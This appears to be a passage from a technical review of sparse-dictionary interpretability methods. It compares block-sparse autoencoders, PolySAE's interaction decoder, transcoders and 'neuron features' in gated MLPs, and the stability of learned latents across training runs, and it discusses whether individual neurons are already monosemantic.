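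A signed latent is also wrong if the two features can occur together and their directions are not exactly opposite. For example, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (−0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of −0.8. When both features have strength 1, x is (0.2, 0.6), and two ordinary latents with suitable encoder rows recover both strengths. A signed latent along d₁ − d₂ = (1.8, −0.6) gets a score of zero, as if neither feature were present. Even when features are mutually exclusive, as the seven days of the week are, a signed latent can represent at most two of them because each direction has only one opposite.

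### Blocks of latents

For concepts such as the days of the week, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, put latents into blocks of fixed size b and switch whole blocks on or off. Their objective is

½‖x − Σ_g D_g z_g‖² + λ · (number of active blocks)

where D_g holds the b atoms of block g, and z_g holds their strengths, which can be negative. They derive it from a prior in which each block is active independently of the others, and an active block's strengths are equally likely to be anywhere in a ball. The latents within a block are therefore completely dependent in whether they are on, while different blocks are independent.

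The simplest encoder computes all scores with one matrix, then keeps the k blocks whose score vectors are longest. If two blocks have scores of (3, 4) and (4.5, 0), their lengths are 5 and 4.5, so with k = 1 the encoder keeps the first block, although the second contains the largest single score. The length indicates how strongly the concept is present, and the direction within the block indicates which version of it. A block of two atoms can represent a circle, which would otherwise need at least three atoms with non-negative activations. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) examines a popular variant in which the atoms in each block are perpendicular and also serve as the encoder rows.

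Fel and colleagues first used artificial data made of circles, spheres and other known shapes. The matching block explained 93–97% of a shape's variance, compared with about 53% for the TopK autoencoder. The test suits blocks by design, because it measures how well a single unit captures each shape.

Their comparison on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, is more informative. They counted the bits needed to transmit an activation vector to a given accuracy, including the list of active units. Identifying which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits, while identifying which 30 of 3,000 latents are active takes about 239. However, the block code must transmit the strength of every latent in an active block, even if the concept needs only one. The total was lowest for blocks of two to four latents, and always lower than for single latents. Even blocks of 16 used only about three dimensions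 on average. In an older image model, one block represented curves of every orientation, which take many latents in an ordinary autoencoder.

One drawback is that individual latents lose their meaning. Rotating a block's atoms within the space they span gives the same reconstructions with different latent strengths, so people have to interpret the block as a whole. They also have to choose b, though *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reduces this problem with a penalty that shrinks the dimensions a block does not need.

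Training may not group related features into the same block. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) found blocks that responded to unrelated regions of images, and uses labelled objects during training to correct this. Fel and colleagues' experiments cover only image models. The prior also treats different blocks as independent, so it cannot make Paris and France more likely to be active together unless both are in the same block. In that case, neither could be active unless the block containing both was selected.

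### PolySAE

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, leave the encoder alone and change the decoder. Their example is the name Starbucks, whose meaning is not the sum of "star" and "coffee". An ordinary autoencoder needs a separate latent for it. PolySAE adds a direction of its own for each pair of active latents:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ (the same for triples)

Here aᵢ is the atom of latent i, and λ₂ and λ₃ are learned weights. If star has strength 2 and coffee 1.5, the decoder adds their pair direction with a weight proportional to the product, 3. If either is absent, it adds nothing for the pair.

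For an autoencoder with 16,384 latents trained on GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, giving every pair of latents its own direction would take about 206 billion parameters. PolySAE instead computes a few weighted sums of the latents, typically 64, and squares them. The square of u₁z₁ + u₂z₂ contains the product 2u₁u₂z₁z₂, so a few squares produce terms for all pairs. This adds only about 3% to the size of the autoencoder, but the pairs must share a few directions.

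Koromilas and colleagues tested the decoder on four language models with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. The F1 score of the best single latent for detecting a known concept rose by about 8 points on average across the 12 combinations of model and autoencoder. The table shows the results with TopK.

| Language model | F1, standard | F1, PolySAE | Squared error, standard | Squared error, PolySAE |
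|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 67.1 | 77.9 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-410M | 71.2 | 77.0 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.9 | 81.9 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67.7 | 68.4 | 1.59 | 1.65 |

PolySAE's reconstruction error was higher in 7 of the 12 combinations. This is odd, because PolySAE is an ordinary autoencoder when λ₂ and λ₃ are zero, so the extra terms should be able to improve the reconstruction. The latents may therefore be better partly because of another change. PolySAE also computes its ordinary atoms from a shared set of directions, and making these directions perpendicular raised F1 on GPT-2 small from 75.0 to 77.9. The ablations start from a decoder that already has the pair and triple terms, so they do not measure how much those terms contribute.

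PolySAE does not model which latents fire together. The strength of a pair's interaction was almost uncorrelated with how often the two latents were active on the same token (r = 0.06). Koromilas and colleagues take this low correlation as a sign that the decoder learns how meanings combine. Some pairs support this, such as "surgery" with "transgender" for gender reassignment surgery. But when GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the stronger interactions, only 12% clearly matched the combined concept.

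Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 small towards 27 combined concepts. For example, adding the atoms for "Canada" and "oil" made the model complete a sentence about a pipeline with "Keystone XL". PolySAE's atoms worked better than a standard autoencoder's for 21 of the concepts. This is evidence that PolySAE learns better atoms, but it doesn't test the interactions, because the interventions added only the two ordinary atoms and not the pair's own direction.

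## Do the latents match what the network computes?

A latent can track a real property of the input even if the network never uses that property. This possibility is the main argument for keeping encoders simple.

### The case for a simple encoder

Suppose a language model is given "17 × 24 =" and an early activation vector contains directions for both numbers. An encoder with several layers could multiply them and turn on a latent for 408, even if the model never multiplies them and gives a wrong answer. Someone looking at the latents would wrongly conclude that the model had computed the product. In a single-projection encoder, each latent computes little more than a neuron in the next layer could compute from the same vector, though the network may not use that information.

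The linear decoder gives some protection against invented latents, because a latent lowers the reconstruction error only if its atom helps to rebuild x, and x has no direction for 408. But the pressure towards sparsity can favour latents that the network doesn't use. For example, a single latent that fires exactly when 17 and 24 are both present can replace two latents if its atom is the sum of their directions. Even a simple encoder can learn this latent, by adding the two dot products and setting the cutoff too high for either number to reach alone.

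Defenders of stronger encoders can reply that the network can also extract properties in several steps, because it has many layers. Layers 6 to 8 may do this for a property that takes three steps to extract from layer 5, and a one-step encoder could miss it.

Researchers can also test whether the network uses a latent by steering with it and checking whether the output changes as the latent's meaning predicts. If they set the strength by hand, this tests only the atom, so two encoders that share an atom but fire on different inputs would give the same result.

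The case for simple encoders would be stronger if removing a latent that detects a concept accurately changed the output no more than removing a random direction of the same size, and weaker if a stronger encoder's latents gave more selective control of the output. BeFOND's lead on RAVEL is evidence of such control, although its atoms also differ from those of the one-pass autoencoders. O'Neill and colleagues found that an MLP encoder's latents are easy to explain, but this doesn't settle the question because a latent can be easy to explain without affecting the output.

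Transcoders allow a more direct comparison, because they imitate an MLP block whose neurons and weights are open to inspection.

### How a gated neuron reads its input

In the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, each MLP neuron computes two weighted sums of the block's input and multiplies them, after passing one through a smooth relative of ReLU:

g = w_gate·x

u = w_up·x

a = f(g)u

The function f is close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large. The neuron multiplies its activation a by a fixed output vector and adds the result to the block's output. Because a depends on two projections of x, a latent that uses only one projection cannot copy it exactly.

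In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that one direction still describes a strongly active neuron well. For large g the activation is roughly the product gu, and

gu = ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)²

If u and g are positive and about equal, the second square is nearly zero, and the activation depends on (w_up + w_gate)·x alone. If u is close to −g, the first square is nearly zero, so the activation is negative and depends on (w_up − w_gate)·x. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign of the activation, with different input directions and opposite output vectors. In 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average input direction at high activation roughly matched this prediction.

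A latent with the row w_up + w_gate is better at detecting large values of the neuron's product than at tracking its size. If g and u are both 3, the latent's score is 6 and the product is 9. If g is 6 and u is 0, the score is still 6 but the neuron is off. Doubling x doubles the score but quadruples the product. The latent can still detect large products because, for positive g and u, the sum g + u is never less than 2√(gu). A latent that fires above 6 therefore catches every such input with a product above 9, along with some inputs on which g and u are unequal and the neuron is weak.

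### Neuron features

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder latent a neuron feature if its encoder row aligns with a neuron's input direction and its atom aligns with the same neuron's output vector. Both cosine similarities must exceed 0.6, or 0.7 in stricter tests. Chance would not produce such matches, because in Gemma 3 4B a random direction's best match among a layer's 20,480 signed neurons would have a similarity of about 0.08.

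Across 13 open transcoders, neuron features were a minority of the latents but accounted for much of the firing. Two-thirds of the way through each model, with a cutoff of 0.6, they made up 4.5% to 39% of the latents and 38% to 83% of all firings. The result depends on the cutoff. At 0.7, averaged over the second half of each model's layers, their share of firings ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded half in seven of the 13.

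Latents and neurons with more similar weights also agree more closely in when they fire. For the typical latent-neuron pair with an encoder similarity above 0.85, the neuron correctly distinguished a token on which the latent fired from one on which it didn't 99.8% of the time. For pairs with a similarity below 0.5, the figure was 61%. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features fired about a third as often as their neurons, so each feature seems to cover only part of what its neuron responds to.

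Two case studies connect neuron features to behaviour that researchers had already traced. In the first, seven of the eight clearest latents for position within a line of text, which help a model predict line breaks, followed the response of a single neuron. The second used Llama-3.1-8B, where earlier work had located addition in 28 neurons of one layer. Removing the contributions of the matching neuron features lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, while removing those of the less aligned latents had no strong effect. Interventions like this are needed to settle the argument over encoders, but this one covers only one task.

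### Matching the Jacobian

The Jacobian of an MLP block is the matrix that maps a small change in its input to the resulting change in its output. In a transcoder, an active latent with encoder row w and atom d contributes the matrix dwᵀ to the Jacobian, so a small input step v changes that latent's contribution to the output by (w·v)d. Shabalin and Piotrowski summed these matrices over the active latents and measured the cosine similarity between the sum and the MLP's Jacobian.

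In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, and its other latents together scored about 0.05. In late layers, keeping an equal number of the MLP's own most active neurons gave a score 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

Part of this result follows from the definition. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, so a latent that copies a neuron's input and output directions will tend to match one of the terms. It is more informative that the other latents add so little, although they account for a large share of firings. But the Jacobian describes only how the output responds to small changes in the input. A latent could correctly predict the block's output when a phrase is present, which is what transcoder training rewards, and still predict that response poorly.

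### Do the same latents appear in every run?

If training an autoencoder uncovers the units a network uses, two runs that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same units. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the latents of two autoencoders one to one, once by encoder row and once by atom, maximizing the average cosine similarity each time. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

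Autoencoders trained from different random seeds on an MLP of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. On Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 latents shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. All of these encoders work in one pass, so a simple encoder does not guarantee that training will produce the same dictionary each time.

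Wider dictionaries agreed less across runs. This fits poorly with the view that each run draws from one fixed list of features, since a wider dictionary should then find more of the list. Different runs may instead divide the same continuous concept, such as calendar years, at different points. Many latents found in only one run had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activations well, but the most similar latent in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10.

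Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a similar test on pairs of TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active latents per token. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Latents | Neuron features | Neuron features that recur | Other latents that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 8,100 | 94% | 9% |
| 262,144 | 14,200 | 89% | 3% |
| About 1 million | 11,500 | 91% | 1% |

The researchers conclude that only neuron features correspond stably to anything in the MLP, but their results with JumpReLU transcoders cast doubt on this as a general claim. In a transcoder with 262,144 latents, about 67,000 recurred in a second run and only about 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurring latents match no single neuron. They have not yet explained these latents.

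Short training may account for some of the instability in the TopK runs. After about 490 million tokens, the encoder rows of the other latents still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, while the rows of neuron features had almost no similarity left to theirs. Paulo and Belrose, who trained on 8 billion tokens, found that longer training makes runs agree more.

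When the encoder rows started at the neurons' input directions, the share of latents with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss sooner. The reconstruction loss therefore does little to determine which directions the encoder reads.

### When are two latents the same?

These percentages depend on comparing weights, which can be misleading. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that two latents can have identical atoms and never fire together, or perpendicular atoms and identical activations, even if both autoencoders reconstruct every input perfectly. For example, two latents could share an atom while each fires on a different half of the inputs where a feature appears.

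What matters for the network is the effect on its output. If the rest of the network were linear, the similarity of two latents' effects would be

(similarity of activations) × (cosine similarity of the atoms' effects on the output)

With values of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, the result is 0.4. Perpendicular atoms can have the same effect on the output, so two latents that fail a test based on weights may still serve the same function. Real networks are not linear, so the formula is only an approximation for small changes.

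Suvorikova and colleagues replace the yes-or-no match with a graded one. Each latent gets a weight equal to its share of the total squared activation. A transport plan then divides that weight among the other autoencoder's latents, favouring those that fire on the same tokens. In a small model trained on children's stories, two latents from different runs both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan assigned 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's weight. The second latent therefore covers nearly everything the first does, and much else.

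They also found that, across three language models and two dictionary sizes, the weakest latents, which together held 10% of the squared activation, accounted for 28–40% of the mismatch between runs. The strongest latents, which together held half, accounted for 16–29%. This fits the transcoder results, in which the latents that recurred most reliably also fired most often.

### Where transcoders do better than neurons

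Neurons would be a poor replacement for latents if they missed concepts that the network represents. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched early layers for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security". For each phrase, they picked the best latent and the best neuron, and checked whether the text that activated each one most strongly contained the phrase. On Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the transcoder latents they picked and none of the neurons. On Qwen3-4B, the figure was 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6% for an ordinary TopK one, so the advantage depends heavily on how researchers train the transcoder.

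On the 113 broader concept-detection tasks, by contrast, the best single neuron beat the best single latent on average in all eight models compared. Each phrase is rare, which may be why it can have its own latent in a large dictionary but not its own neuron in a fixed set.

Transcoders also reconstruct the MLP's output better than a small set of neurons does. The researchers kept only the most active neurons and learned one linear map to correct the result. This changed Gemma 3 4B's predictions less than the transcoders did but had a higher reconstruction error (FVU). They trained the map partly to preserve those predictions, whereas transcoders are ordinarily trained only for reconstruction, so the comparison of predictions probably gives the neurons an advantage.

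When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it activated three neurons in layer 22 that each had several meanings. Transcoder latents each combined two to four neurons, but some responded only to red.

### The argument for neurons as units

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that most neurons already have one main meaning. Excerpts in the newsletter thezvi include a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that treats each sign of a neuron as a separate unit, as Shabalin and Piotrowski do. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these units have one main function, often with minor related ones, and another 7% have two related functions. The other 2–4% remain unexplained.

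Cammarata attributes the apparent mixtures to neurons generalising outwards from a central meaning. One neuron began as a detector of "iy", came to include "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata also reinterprets an image-model neuron that fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars as a detector of V-shaped contours. Researchers had long cited that neuron as a case of arbitrary mixing.

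The headline numbers overstate the improvement over earlier results because the earlier test was stricter. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* compares the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons that Cammarata could interpret in 2023 with about 70% of a random sample of 500 now. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the 2023 figure counted the 5,203 neurons, out of about 307,000, for which a short explanation by GPT-4 captured over half of the variance in activation. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test if its weaker activations follow no simple pattern.

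IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, as calling the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and some of its examples still look to him like mixtures. He also worries that explaining part of a neuron's behavior doesn't guarantee a complete explanation. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might mean something quite different when it fires together with another neuron.

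Shabalin and Piotrowski's results support both positions. In their tests, a neuron's strongest activations were about as coherent as a transcoder latent's, which fits Cammarata's audit. But across the full range of activations, neurons were noticeably less coherent than latents. In the "red" example, the combination is clearer than any of its members.

Even if every neuron had one meaning, we would still need to decompose the activation vectors between blocks. Each MLP block in Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 2,560 dimensions. The neurons' output vectors therefore can't all be orthogonal, and working out which neurons contributed to x from x alone is again a sparse coding problem.
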